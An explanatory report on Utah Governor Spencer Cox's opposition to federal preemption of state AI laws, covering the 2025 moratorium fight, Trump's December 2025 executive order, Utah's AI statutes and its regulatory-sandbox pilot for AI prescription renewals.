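# Utah Governor Spencer Cox's opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws

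## How the federal government tried to limit state AI laws

In 2025, Utah Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, argued that states must stay free to regulate harms from artificial intelligence. He opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws and pressed for a different executive order from the one President Donald Trump signed that December.

Both federal efforts aimed at preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law where the two conflict. In an analysis of Trump's order, the law firm Ropes & Gray distinguishes two kinds of preemption. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation states that it supersedes state law. In implied preemption, a court infers that it does from the structure and purpose of the federal law, for instance because a state rule obstructs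 a federal objective. Congress can therefore displace at least some state AI laws by passing a statute.

A president cannot preempt state laws by executive order, which only instructs officials in the executive branch. Bullock (2025) writes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, that Trump's order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". Those officials can go to court, write regulations under powers that Congress has already given them, or look for grants to withhold. Even a sound preemption claim has no effect until someone raises it in a lawsuit and a judge accepts it. Companies must obey the state law in the meantime, so the signing of Trump's order did not change their duties under Utah law.

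Legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025, and by Ropes & Gray's count 38 states adopted some. Some state AI laws set development rules, which govern how companies build, test or document AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), for example, requires developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to create safety protocols. Other laws set use rules, which govern what an AI product may do to people. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, for example, entitles consumers to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Some statutes combine the two. According to the Justice Department (2026), Colorado's SB24-205 put disclosure, reporting and prevention duties on the developers of algorithms for purposes such as mortgage lending and job-candidate selection, and on the companies that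 deploy them. Neither of the federal efforts of 2025 distinguished between development rules and use rules.

### The moratorium of 2025

In the spring of 2025, the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the large tax and spending bill of Trump's second term. The House did not include federal AI rules to replace the state ones, so for most purposes no AI-specific rules would have been in force.

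In the Senate, Republican leaders wanted to pass the bill through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but limits a bill to spending and revenue. A ban on enforcing state AI laws did not fit well within those limits on its own, so senators tied it to federal funding. States that wanted a share of $500 million in grants for AI infrastructure would have had to pause enforcement of their AI laws. The grants were part of the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion federal fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. Bullock notes that a final revision also tried to exempt state laws on child online safety.

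Despite these changes, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the bill, after heavy press scrutiny and opposition from both parties. Fewer senators probably opposed preemption itself, since those who wanted a single federal standard could still reject a moratorium that did not set one.

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025 through the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defense policy bill that attracts unrelated proposals because Congress almost always passes it. Congress left preemption out of that bill too. The law firm Ropes & Gray suggests that the two refusals could serve in court as evidence that Congress does not intend to bar states from regulating AI. A draft executive order on state AI laws had leaked by then, and Trump signed a very similar text on 11 December 2025.

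### What the December 2025 order contains

Executive Order 14365 opens with Trump's complaints about state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025). He argues that fifty different regimes create a "patchwork" that is hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. He also objects that some states push companies to build ideological bias into their models, singling out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", and that some regulate beyond their own borders. Section 2 makes it U.S. policy to sustain American dominance in AI "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Most of the later sections use that standard to determine which state laws are acceptable, but the order never defines how much burden is minimal.

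Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws inconsistent with the policy in section 2. The task force needs a legal ground to win a case, because inconsistency with the policy is not enough. Under the order, it can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment.

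The commerce argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. This doctrine, drawn from Congress's constitutional power over trade between the states, lets courts strike down some state laws that obstruct that trade even where Congress has passed no law. Bullock expects the argument to fail against the laws that its supporters most want to remove. Bullock reads *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) as holding that a state law generally survives unless it purposefully discriminates against out-of-state business, which the prominent state AI laws do not do. Supporters of a challenge prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court may strike down an even-handed law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued along these lines that the state safety proposals would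 do little for safety. But to accept that argument, a judge would have to overrule a legislature on how well a safety law will work, and *Pike* itself concerned a rule about where to pack cantaloupes, which involved no safety interest.

The argument from existing federal regulations is even weaker for now, because there are few federal AI regulations for a state law to contradict. Ropes & Gray points out that the federal government could also have difficulty establishing standing to sue, which requires a concrete interest that the state law harms. Courts usually grant standing readily when the government defends its own laws, but the order itself states that no national standard exists yet.

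Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies "onerous" laws and laws to refer to the task force. It must at least cover laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution, including the First Amendment. The disclosure category could include rules on AI development, such as SB 53, and rules on AI use, such as what a chatbot must tell its user. The Secretary may also identify state laws that promote innovation, so a state's inclusion would not necessarily mean its laws were considered onerous.

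The first part of Section 5 covers the BEAD funds that remain after states have paid for building networks, which the order calls non-deployment funds. Bullock puts these at more than $21 billion. Within 90 days, the Commerce Department was to issue a notice making states with onerous AI laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The second part requires every federal agency to review its discretionary grants and determine whether it may require states either not to enact a conflicting AI law or, if they already have one, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while they receive the grant.

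Bullock regards section 5 as the part of the order most likely to change what states do. Bullock also cites Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argued during the fight over the moratorium that small conservative states with tight budgets and many rural residents need the broadband money, while California and New York can afford to refuse it and keep enforcing their laws. Republican politicians also have more reason to avoid a quarrel with a Republican president. If this is right, the order puts more pressure on a state like Utah than on the states whose laws prompted it.

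The order also gives tasks to two independent commissions. Section 6 directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates interstate communications, to open a proceeding on whether to set a federal standard for what companies must report and disclose about their AI models. The standard would preempt conflicting state laws. The proceeding is due within 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes its list, so there is no deadline until the list is published. The commission's authority to preempt state AI laws is also doubtful, because the preemption clause that Ropes & Gray examines, section 253 of the Communications Act, covers "telecommunications services", and it is not obvious that an AI model is one.

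Section 7 gave the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, 90 days to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The theory is that a company that adjusts its model to satisfy an anti-discrimination law, for example, may be deceiving its customers about what the model would otherwise have told them. States can point out that courts and regulators have not traditionally treated the federal ban as displacing state law, and that states enforce their own consumer protection statutes alongside it, often in cooperation with the commission.

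Finally, section 8 instructs two White House advisers, David Sacks (AI and cryptocurrency) and Michael Kratsios (science and technology), to prepare a legislative recommendation. This is the only part of the order that points towards full preemption, but it has the least force of its own because a recommendation changes nothing unless Congress enacts it.

### The exception for child safety

Section 8 contains the order's only exceptions. Under subsection (b), the legislative recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws" on child safety, computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), the state's own purchase and use of AI, or "other topics as shall be determined". Because this wording applies to the recommendation, the exceptions limit only what the two advisers may ask Congress to do.

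Sections 3, 4 and 5 have no equivalent. As written, they allow the task force to sue over a child-safety law, the Commerce Department to list it as onerous, and an agency to consider tying grant conditions to it. Section 1 mentions children only as a subject that a future national framework should cover.

Some right-leaning commentators answered that this danger is theoretical, because officials would use their discretion to leave child-safety laws alone. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives that view some support. It reports that the White House said it would not target state laws that seek to prevent fraud and protect consumers and children. That statement may indicate how officials will act, but it isn't binding. Bullock adds that "child safety" is a broad category with no settled definition, so a legislature could rewrite many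 of the laws the White House most dislikes as child-safety laws, which would give officials a reason to read the promise narrowly. A state with chatbot laws like Utah's therefore depends on the administration's restraint for protection, not on the order.

### How far officials had carried out the order by December 2026

The Commerce Department's list of state AI laws is the least certain part of an incomplete record. On 5 March 2026, S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* reported that the list was expected by 11 March. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* reports that the department published it on 11 March and named Colorado's act and SB 53. A wiki entry is weak evidence for an official act with legal consequences for states, and without confirmation from the department or a major news organisation, it does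 not establish that the list exists. It is also unknown whether Utah is on it.

The threat to broadband money also remained unresolved well past its deadline. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency announced another round of grants for building networks in early September 2026 and left other uses of the money to later guidance. A bipartisan group of senators was still pressing for that guidance at the end of the month, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Exclusion from the non-deployment funds is a weak penalty while no state knows how it may spend them, though a cautious legislature might still hold back a bill until the rules are clear.

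On 1 July 2026, more than three months after its deadline, the Federal Trade Commission released a proposed policy statement on AI chatbots. Under the proposal, companies may violate federal law if their chatbots give answers that reflect "ideological objectives," Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, a company that alters or steers its model's outputs to comply with legislation in Colorado or other states risks federal enforcement. Companies could therefore face a federal penalty for obeying a state law that no court has struck down.

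On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's SB24-205, and on 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case. This was the department's first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department alleged that the law violates the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. It did not use the commerce argument that the order lists first. The announcement did not mention the task force or the order, although one official's complaint that such laws "force AI models to produce false results" repeats the order's wording.

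That silence may explain why the Associated Press wrote in mid-June, seven weeks after the Colorado filing, that the White House had given no indication of having enforced the order by going to court against a state's AI law or by withholding money. The report is consistent with the filing if one counts only suits that the federal government starts itself, or only those it brings expressly under the order. But a reader who saw only the June report would underestimate what the Justice Department had done. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that by July Colorado had repealed the rules.

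The department then acted more cautiously in Minnesota. A state law that came into force in August 2026 bars the operators of websites, apps and software from letting users "nudify" or sexually alter images with AI, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI had sued in July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's view in someone else's case. The department took no side on whether the judge should block the law, but it argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry. The judge heard arguments the next day and had not ruled when Constantin wrote. The filing matters beyond Minnesota because the law regulates how AI is used, and its protective purpose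 is close to those the White House had said it would leave alone.

Neither case is a suit by the United States against a state, and neither involves Utah. The White House intervened against a Utah bill, HB 286, in 2026, before it could become law. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes a newer task force, easily confused with the one in section 3, that coordinates the department's own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI rather than challenging state laws.

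The administration also released a legislative framework for Congress to adopt, which combined preemption of state laws with protections for children, intellectual property and free speech. By mid-June Congress had not acted on it. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans were among the sponsors, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press. Illinois lawmakers voted almost unanimously for a rule on AI development that goes beyond California's by requiring an independent audit of whether developers follow their own safety policies. By October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted Illinois with California and New York among the states that had enacted frontier AI laws. The number of bills is a crude measure of whether federal pressure deterred states, because it omits bills that legislators narrowed or never filed.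 The same Associated Press report found lawmakers moving from broad statutes to more targeted ones, but attributed the change to earlier vetoes and to governors who thought the broad versions were too hard on the industry.

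## What Utah's AI laws require

Cox was defending a small body of state law, mostly consumer protection. It began with the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (SB 149), which took effect on 1 May 2024. The bill that created the act, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), defines generative AI as a system that learns from data, interacts with people through text, audio or images, and produces unscripted output with little or no human oversight.

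Under the act's main rule, a business accused of breaking one of the state's consumer protection statutes cannot defend itself by blaming generative AI for the statement or action at issue. For example, if a shop's chatbot sells a used phone as new, the shop cannot use the chatbot's role as a defense. The state must still prove the violation, including any intent that the consumer protection statute requires. The criminal code now has a similar provision for people who commit an offense with the help of generative AI.

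SB 149 also required businesses to tell customers that they were dealing with generative AI, but only if the customers asked. People in occupations that require a state license or certification had to tell clients without being asked, either aloud at the start of a conversation or in a message before a written exchange. The state's Division of Consumer Protection could impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

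Senator Kirk Cullimore, the Republican who sponsored the act, soon decided that it was too broad, according to Route Fifty's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025). Cox signed two bills in late March 2025 that narrowed it, according to Gluck's (2025) *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*. Under SB 226, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), a business has to tell customers they are talking to AI only if they ask a "clear and unambiguous" question about it. A licensed professional has to disclose AI unprompted only in a high-risk interaction, which is one that collects sensitive data, such as health or financial records, or gives personalized advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. An accountant whose chatbot only gives out opening hours no longer has to disclose that it is AI. A company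 is safe from enforcement of the disclosure rules if its AI identifies itself at the outset and throughout the conversation.

SB 226 kept the rule against blaming AI and moved the Policy Act's expiry date from May 2025 to 1 July 2027. That date applies to the chapter on the state's AI office, not to the new disclosure chapter, so the disclosure duties would outlast the office unless the legislature acted.

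### Mental health chatbots

Cox signed a third bill that March, HB 452, which has Utah's most detailed rules for a single type of AI product. The bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like those between a patient and a therapist. It applies only if the supplier presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. The law exempts products that only deliver scripted material, such as guided meditations, and those that only connect users with a human therapist.

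A supplier may not sell or share what users type, or health information that identifies them. Exceptions cover health information that a provider requests with the user's consent, that the user wants a health plan to have, or that a contractor needs to make the chatbot work. The chatbot may advertise a product in conversation only if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. The supplier may not use a user's messages to select or tailor advertisements, except to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a user's first use, when the user returns after more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. Fines can reach $2,500 for each violation and $5,000 for violating a court or administrative order.

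HB 452 also offers suppliers a defense if the state accuses them of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under its licensing law, such as practicing therapy without a license. To use the defense, a supplier must file a written safety policy with the state and follow it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development and how the supplier tests the chatbot before release to ensure that it poses no greater risk than a human therapist would. The supplier must also keep records of the training data it used and the foundation models (the general-purpose models the product is built on). Suppliers that do not want the defense do not have to take these steps.

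### Other laws, including those of 2026

Utah's other AI laws up to 2025 are mostly narrow. According to MultiState's *Utah AI Policy Overview*, HB 366 bars courts from relying solely on an algorithm in decisions about pretrial release or probation, SB 131 requires disclosure of synthetic media in political advertising, and SB 180 requires a human to review police reports written with AI. Several criminal laws extend existing sexual offenses to AI-generated images. SB 271 protects people against unauthorized commercial copies of their identity and bans distributing tools designed primarily to make such copies.

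The most significant addition of 2026 is HB 276, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cox signed it on 24 March, according to the Utah Governor's Office's *Gov. Cox signs 47 bills in the 2026 General Legislative Session* (2026). The first half of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026) bars online services that generate intimate images from giving a user a fake one of a recognizable person without that person's consent. Victims can sue for damages. A service can avoid liability by maintaining safeguards and a consent system, or by blocking all intimate images. Social media platforms must remove reported fakes within 48 hours, the same limit as in the federal Take It Down Act.

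The second half concerns provenance data, hidden information in a file that shows where it came from. Producers of publicly available generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users must embed this data in the images, video and audio their systems create, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable. Text is exempt. Large platforms must let users inspect the data and may not knowingly remove it. Camera and phone makers have similar duties for devices produced from 2028.

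Another 2026 law, SB 256, makes clear that using AI to create content does not exempt anyone from libel law, according to BillTrack50's *Identity Protection Modifications* (2026). HB 438, a bill on companion chatbots, did not pass, according to the legal tracker Ungovr. HB 286, which would have required safety plans from large AI developers, also did not pass. KSL reported in *Utah governor signs order for 'pro-human' AI integration into state government* (2026) that Cox also signed an executive order on how state agencies adopt AI.

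### How the regulatory agreements work

The 2024 act also created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. Cox and Margaret Busse, the head of Utah's Commerce Department, made this program the center of their case for the state's approach in *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They argued that premature rules can stop useful products from reaching anyone, while early inaction on social media had led to lasting harm. Their middle ground was to let companies experiment under supervision and to write laws based on the results.

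Under SB 149, a company applying to the office must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, that the benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks, and that it has a plan to monitor those risks. The office then negotiates an agreement with the company and whichever agency normally enforces the rules in question. The agreement limits who may use the product and where, sets safeguards, and specifies the relief, which may be a lower fine, time to fix a violation before any penalty, or something tailored to the product. All other laws still apply. The company reports its results and must immediately disclose any harm to consumers, and the office can remove the company at any time and for any reason. Every year, the office reports its findings to a legislative committee and recommends legislation.

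SB 149 limits an agreement to 12 months, with one 12-month extension. The office's director, Zach Boyd, has described terms of one to three years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A three-year term would be longer than the 2024 text allows.

The office's first agreements were with ElizaChat, whose app offers mental health support to teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions, the National Law Review reports. The office also studied AI and mental health more broadly. After consulting hundreds of people, it recommended limits on data sales and targeted advertising, along with legal protection for developers who follow good practice. Cox and Busse write that these recommendations became HB 452. The office's research therefore led to at least one law, though the consultation seems to have contributed more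 to it than any product test did.

### Renewing prescriptions with AI

Utah's agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, lets AI do work that the law reserves for clinicians. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the company's AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances. The approved medication list has 192 entries, including vitamins, antidepressants and blood thinners.

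A patient first proves their identity and photographs the prescription label or bottle. The system checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent health changes. It approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

In return for these safeguards, the state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to enforce its unlawful conduct rules, including those against practicing without a license, over the renewals. It gave similar protection to clinicians who are only the named prescriber and never deal with the patient. The agreement also exempts the AI from a telehealth requirement to keep medical records and make them available to patients. It does not waive privacy law or a patient's right to sue, and a state cannot waive federal law. Federal rules do not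 technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Human review decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors check every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it has been sent. After that, they review a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent. Doctronic must report each month how often its AI approved or denied a request and how often doctors agreed.

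The pilot began in January 2026. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote a letter urging the state to suspend it. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were still approving every renewal. That addressed the concern about current patients but not the one about later phases, when the AI would act first.

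*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office's public page on the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Where doctors and the AI disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. TechTarget reports that, in data released later, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and sent the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors mostly agreed with its recommendations.

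Those reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small, so the office has started an independent review. The American College of Physicians also objects that agreement rates alone cannot show that the tool is safe to use without a doctor's approval. A renewal request is sometimes a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and a doctor who reviews the AI's version of the case may miss the same signs the AI did.

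The office posted a draft law on clinical AI on 24 November 2026, for the legislature's 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), AI systems that act before a clinician reviews the individual case could operate only under one of the office's agreements. Checking a sample, or checking after the output has reached the patient, would not count as meaningful review. Doctronic's second and third phases rely on those checks, so the draft would keep such a service in the supervised program and off the general market. The draft would also make whoever controls such a system, including its developer, liable for malpractice. The draft's caution is reasonable because results from the first phase cannot show how the AI performs without a doctor's prior approval.

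### Whether Utah tells companies how to build AI

In June 2025 Cox said that Utah's approach does not tell AI companies how to develop their models, according to the Deseret News. Cullimore similarly said that Utah's laws differ from "foundational regulations" that restrict the kind of technology companies can develop.

At the time, Utah's AI laws mostly regulated how AI was used rather than how it was developed. The disclosure duties and the mandatory parts of HB 452 govern use, and no Utah law limited how a company trained a general-purpose model or how capable it could be. But the optional defense in HB 452 encourages suppliers to test and document their products in a particular way, so it influences development without requiring anything. SB 271 also restricts a very narrow kind of technology by banning certain identity-copying tools.

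HB 276 is a clearer exception. Cox signed it less than four months after repeating, in Cabrera's *'States must act'*, that government should not tell companies how to develop AI. Its provenance rule requires companies that make generative AI systems to build in a feature, although they could add the hidden data after the model has produced an image, without changing the model. Cox's claim therefore still holds for how companies train models, but no longer for how they design AI products.

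Cox also said that AI companies "actually support what we're doing," but there is less evidence for this. Cox and Busse write that HB 452 had broad support from developers, but the only company they name is ElizaChat, which was receiving relief from state rules. That a company wants an exemption is weak evidence that it supports the rules that remain. Both statements predate HB 276, which places duties on much larger companies.

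### Which laws the federal efforts would have reached

Cullimore told the Deseret News that the moratorium was drafted so broadly that it "potentially encompassed all of that stuff," meaning Utah's existing laws. This is a sponsor's interpretation, not a court's, but it is plausible for rules that apply only because a company uses AI. It is less convincing where Utah applies an older law to AI, or for the office's agreements, which relax rules rather than impose them. Under the Senate's version, Utah could have kept enforcing its laws by giving up the federal grants.

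The December 2025 order names two targets: state laws that require AI to alter truthful outputs and those that require disclosures unconstitutionally. No Utah law clearly does the first. Several require disclosure, but courts generally give states leeway to require plain factual statements from businesses, and "this is AI" fits that description. The Commerce Department can also call other laws "onerous," a term vague enough to cover almost any of them.

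| Utah law | Kind of rule | Would the moratorium have blocked it? | Do the order's criteria reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blaming AI (SB 149, SB 226) | Use | Doubtful: the underlying duties bind every business | Probably not |
| Disclosure of AI (SB 226) | Use | Probably | Only if the disclosure is unconstitutional |
| Chatbot duties (HB 452) | Use | Probably | Same test for the notices |
| Chatbot defense (HB 452) | Development, but optional | Doubtful: it imposes no duty | Only as "onerous," a poor fit |
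| Regulatory agreements (SB 149) | Neither | Probably not | No; they could count as promoting innovation |
| Provenance data (HB 276) | Both | Probably, from 2027 | Yes, if the disclosure is unconstitutional |
| Fake intimate images (HB 276) | Use | Probably, from 2027 | Only as "onerous" |
| Political advertising (SB 131) | Use | Probably | Yes, if the disclosure is unconstitutional |
| Identity and libel (SB 271, SB 256) | Use, plus a ban on some tools | Partly: both extend older law | Only as "onerous" |
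| Sexual offenses involving AI images | Use | Doubtful: they extend existing crimes | Unlikely |
| Courts and police (HB 366, SB 180) | Use, by the state | Uncertain | Unlikely |

HB 276 probably carries the most risk of a federal challenge among these laws. Its provenance rule puts a disclosure duty directly on large AI developers, and its rules on fake intimate images resemble the Minnesota law that the Justice Department criticized for going further than federal law. Utah wrote its platform rules to match the federal takedown duty, but the consent system it expects of image generators is not limited to what federal law requires.

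## What Cox argued in 2025, and the objections

Cox at first wanted Congress, in effect, to restrain other states' AI laws but spare Utah's. In a PBS broadcast on 10 June 2025, he said he hoped the final One Big Beautiful Bill Act would leave room for Utah's "smart type of regulation" while blocking "the bad kind." He agreed with supporters of the bill's moratorium on state AI laws that "a hodgepodge" of such laws would make the United States fall behind in a global race. According to the Deseret News, he also said that several House members had told his team they were unaware of the moratorium when they voted for the bill.

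Sixty-two Utah legislators went further that week, signing a letter to the state's members of Congress written by Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work at Google. They wanted the moratorium removed from the bill altogether because it would "undermine state sovereignty" and "freeze progress," according to FOX 13 News' *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Senator Kirk Cullimore signed the letter but told the Deseret News that federal conditions aimed only at "foundational regulation" would be appropriate.

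Cox and Busse did not mention the moratorium in their 12 June op-ed. They wrote that Utah's aim with AI was to "regulate it better," not to regulate it more, and they invited federal agencies and other states to consider the state's model.

### The governors' letter of 27 June

On 27 June, Cox and 16 other Republican governors wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led the effort, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill*, and had attacked the moratorium in a Washington Post op-ed earlier that week. The Republican governors (2025) asked Congress to "strip this provision from the bill," which went beyond the redrafting Cox had hoped for on 10 June. They did not distinguish between smart and bad regulation. They objected that Congress would take away any state's right to regulate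 AI "in any way" without a proper public debate.

The governors objected to nothing else in the bill. They praised its tax cuts, welfare changes and border measures, and endorsed "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance." They accepted that AI was the next front in industrial competition with China, but wrote that America should not sacrifice its people's health, safety and prosperity in that fight.

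In the letter, the governors cited Utah as an example of sensible state lawmaking, along with Arkansas's laws on copyright and sexually explicit AI images. They wrote that Utah law "requires disclosure if someone is interacting with AI." This is too broad, because under amendments Cox had signed in March, most businesses had to disclose only when a customer clearly asked.

The governors also described the moratorium as an unconditional ten-year ban, which fits the House version better than the Senate's funding condition. On the day of the letter, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what a reconciliation bill may contain, cleared the provision on the understanding that the condition applied only to the $500 million in AI grants. KSL's *Some Utah GOP lawmakers push back against federal pause on AI laws* said the result would probably be the same as a ban. That prediction is plausible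 for a state that needs the money, but it depends on what states would choose.

After the letter, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn proposed a revision that cut the freeze to five years. The revision exempted state laws on deceptive business practices, children's online safety and the misuse of someone's name or likeness, CIO Dive reports. On their face, these exemptions covered a good part of what Utah had enacted, so the revision came fairly close to what Cox had asked for on 10 June. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said the new language "fixes nothing," and the Senate soon removed the whole provision.

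Cox does not appear to have signed any other joint governors' letter on state AI laws in 2025. In May, Utah Attorney General Derek Brown and colleagues from across the country signed a letter opposing the moratorium. In November, 12 Republican legislators from Utah signed a letter against putting preemption into the annual defense bill. MacKenzie, in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, counts signers from 43 states, including 176 Democrats and 103 Republicans.

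### "Federal incursion" and pro-human AI

Cox used his broadest language in an NPR interview that aired on 28 November, *Utah Gov. Spencer Cox says states should retain power to regulate AI*, telling Inskeep he was "very worried about any type of federal incursion" into states' ability to regulate AI. He was talking about AI "as it impacts our kids and our families, our schools," though the first remark, taken alone, would rule out even a strict federal child-safety law that replaced state ones. But he wanted the country to build data centers and the power plants to supply them quickly, because otherwise China and Russia would.

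Four days later, at a state AI summit in Salt Lake City, Cox announced the initiative he calls pro-human AI. Its two principles are that AI should be "human-guided," so that people stay in control of systems they can understand and hold to account, and "human-enhancing," so that it expands what people can do. The state plans to apply them in six areas: workforce, industry, state government, academia, learning and public policy. The Deseret News (2025) reported that the plans included a research consortium, an award for companies and $10 million for training workers in AI, energy and other advanced technologies. Most of this is spending and coordination, which federal preemption would hardly affect. The exception is public policy, where Cox expected bills on AI companions and deepfakes.

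Busse said the state might also regulate where AI was "manipulating us" or "harming us," according to FOX 13 News' *Cox announces 'pro-human' AI initiative for Utah*. Cox asked whether AI serves humankind or is "making us dumber and worse." That question is harmless enough as a guide to spending, but it is a very loose test for legislation, because a company could not tell from it what Utah might restrict next.

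In the same speech, Cox said he would "much prefer" a Congress that could pass a bill. "But if it is not going to function, then the states must act," he said, in remarks Cabrera reported, and he promised to fight for their ability to do so. Here Cox presented state regulation as a fallback for a failing Congress, whereas the governors had treated it in their letter as a right worth defending for its own sake. But he also said that Utah would move ahead regardless of what Congress did.

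### What Cox said about the December order

On 8 December, Trump announced on social media that he would sign an order on state AI laws, writing that there "must be only One Rulebook" (LexisNexis, 2025). Cox responded on X before Trump signed the order on 11 December, proposing an alternative "focused on human flourishing" (quoted in KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation*). He wrote that his version would protect children, preserve "our values" and strengthen American competitiveness, and that states "must help protect children and families."

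In his short post, Cox offered a counterproposal but did not say what it would contain or whether it would let the federal government challenge any state laws. He wrote the post before the order was signed, so he could not have been judging the final text. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the draft that leaked in November lacked the limits on preemption that the White House later added to the order's request for legislation.

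*What Utah leaders say about Trump's preemption on AI state regulations* (Cabrera, 2025) reports that Cox's office did not reply to a request for comment the day after the signing. Other Utah Republicans responded but disagreed about the order. Fiefia called it "an overreaching act" that disregarded the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. Cullimore thought Trump was "looking more at California, Colorado, New York," and expected that Utah would still be able to regulate how AI deals with consumers.

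A week later, Cox published a National Review op-ed with Busse and Jefferson Moss, the head of the state's economic development office. Utah's Pro-Human AI Initiative's *News & Media* dates it to 18 December. The op-ed's subheading calls a strong national AI framework "essential" and says that states can help make AI serve families and workers. Utah Policy's summary, *America needs AI that is pro-human*, mentions "recent federal moves to regulate AI" and a warning that innovation must not come at children's expense, but no criticism of the order itself. Cox's known statements from 2025 therefore show that he wanted a different order, but not that he condemned the one Trump signed.

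### The case for preemption

At the signing, Trump said he wanted "one central source of approval" because a company that needed approval from 50 states would not get it, even for a reasonable change. His AI adviser, David Sacks, said state legislatures were considering over a thousand AI bills and had already passed more than a hundred, with "50 states running in 50 different directions," the Deseret News (2025) reported.

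Trump's description does not match the laws in dispute. Utah's statutes, California's SB 53 and Colorado's SB24-205 do not require a company to get state approval before it releases a model. Sacks's figures measure legislative activity better than they measure the burden on companies, because a count of AI laws includes many that impose no duties on most developers, such as Utah's rule on police reports.

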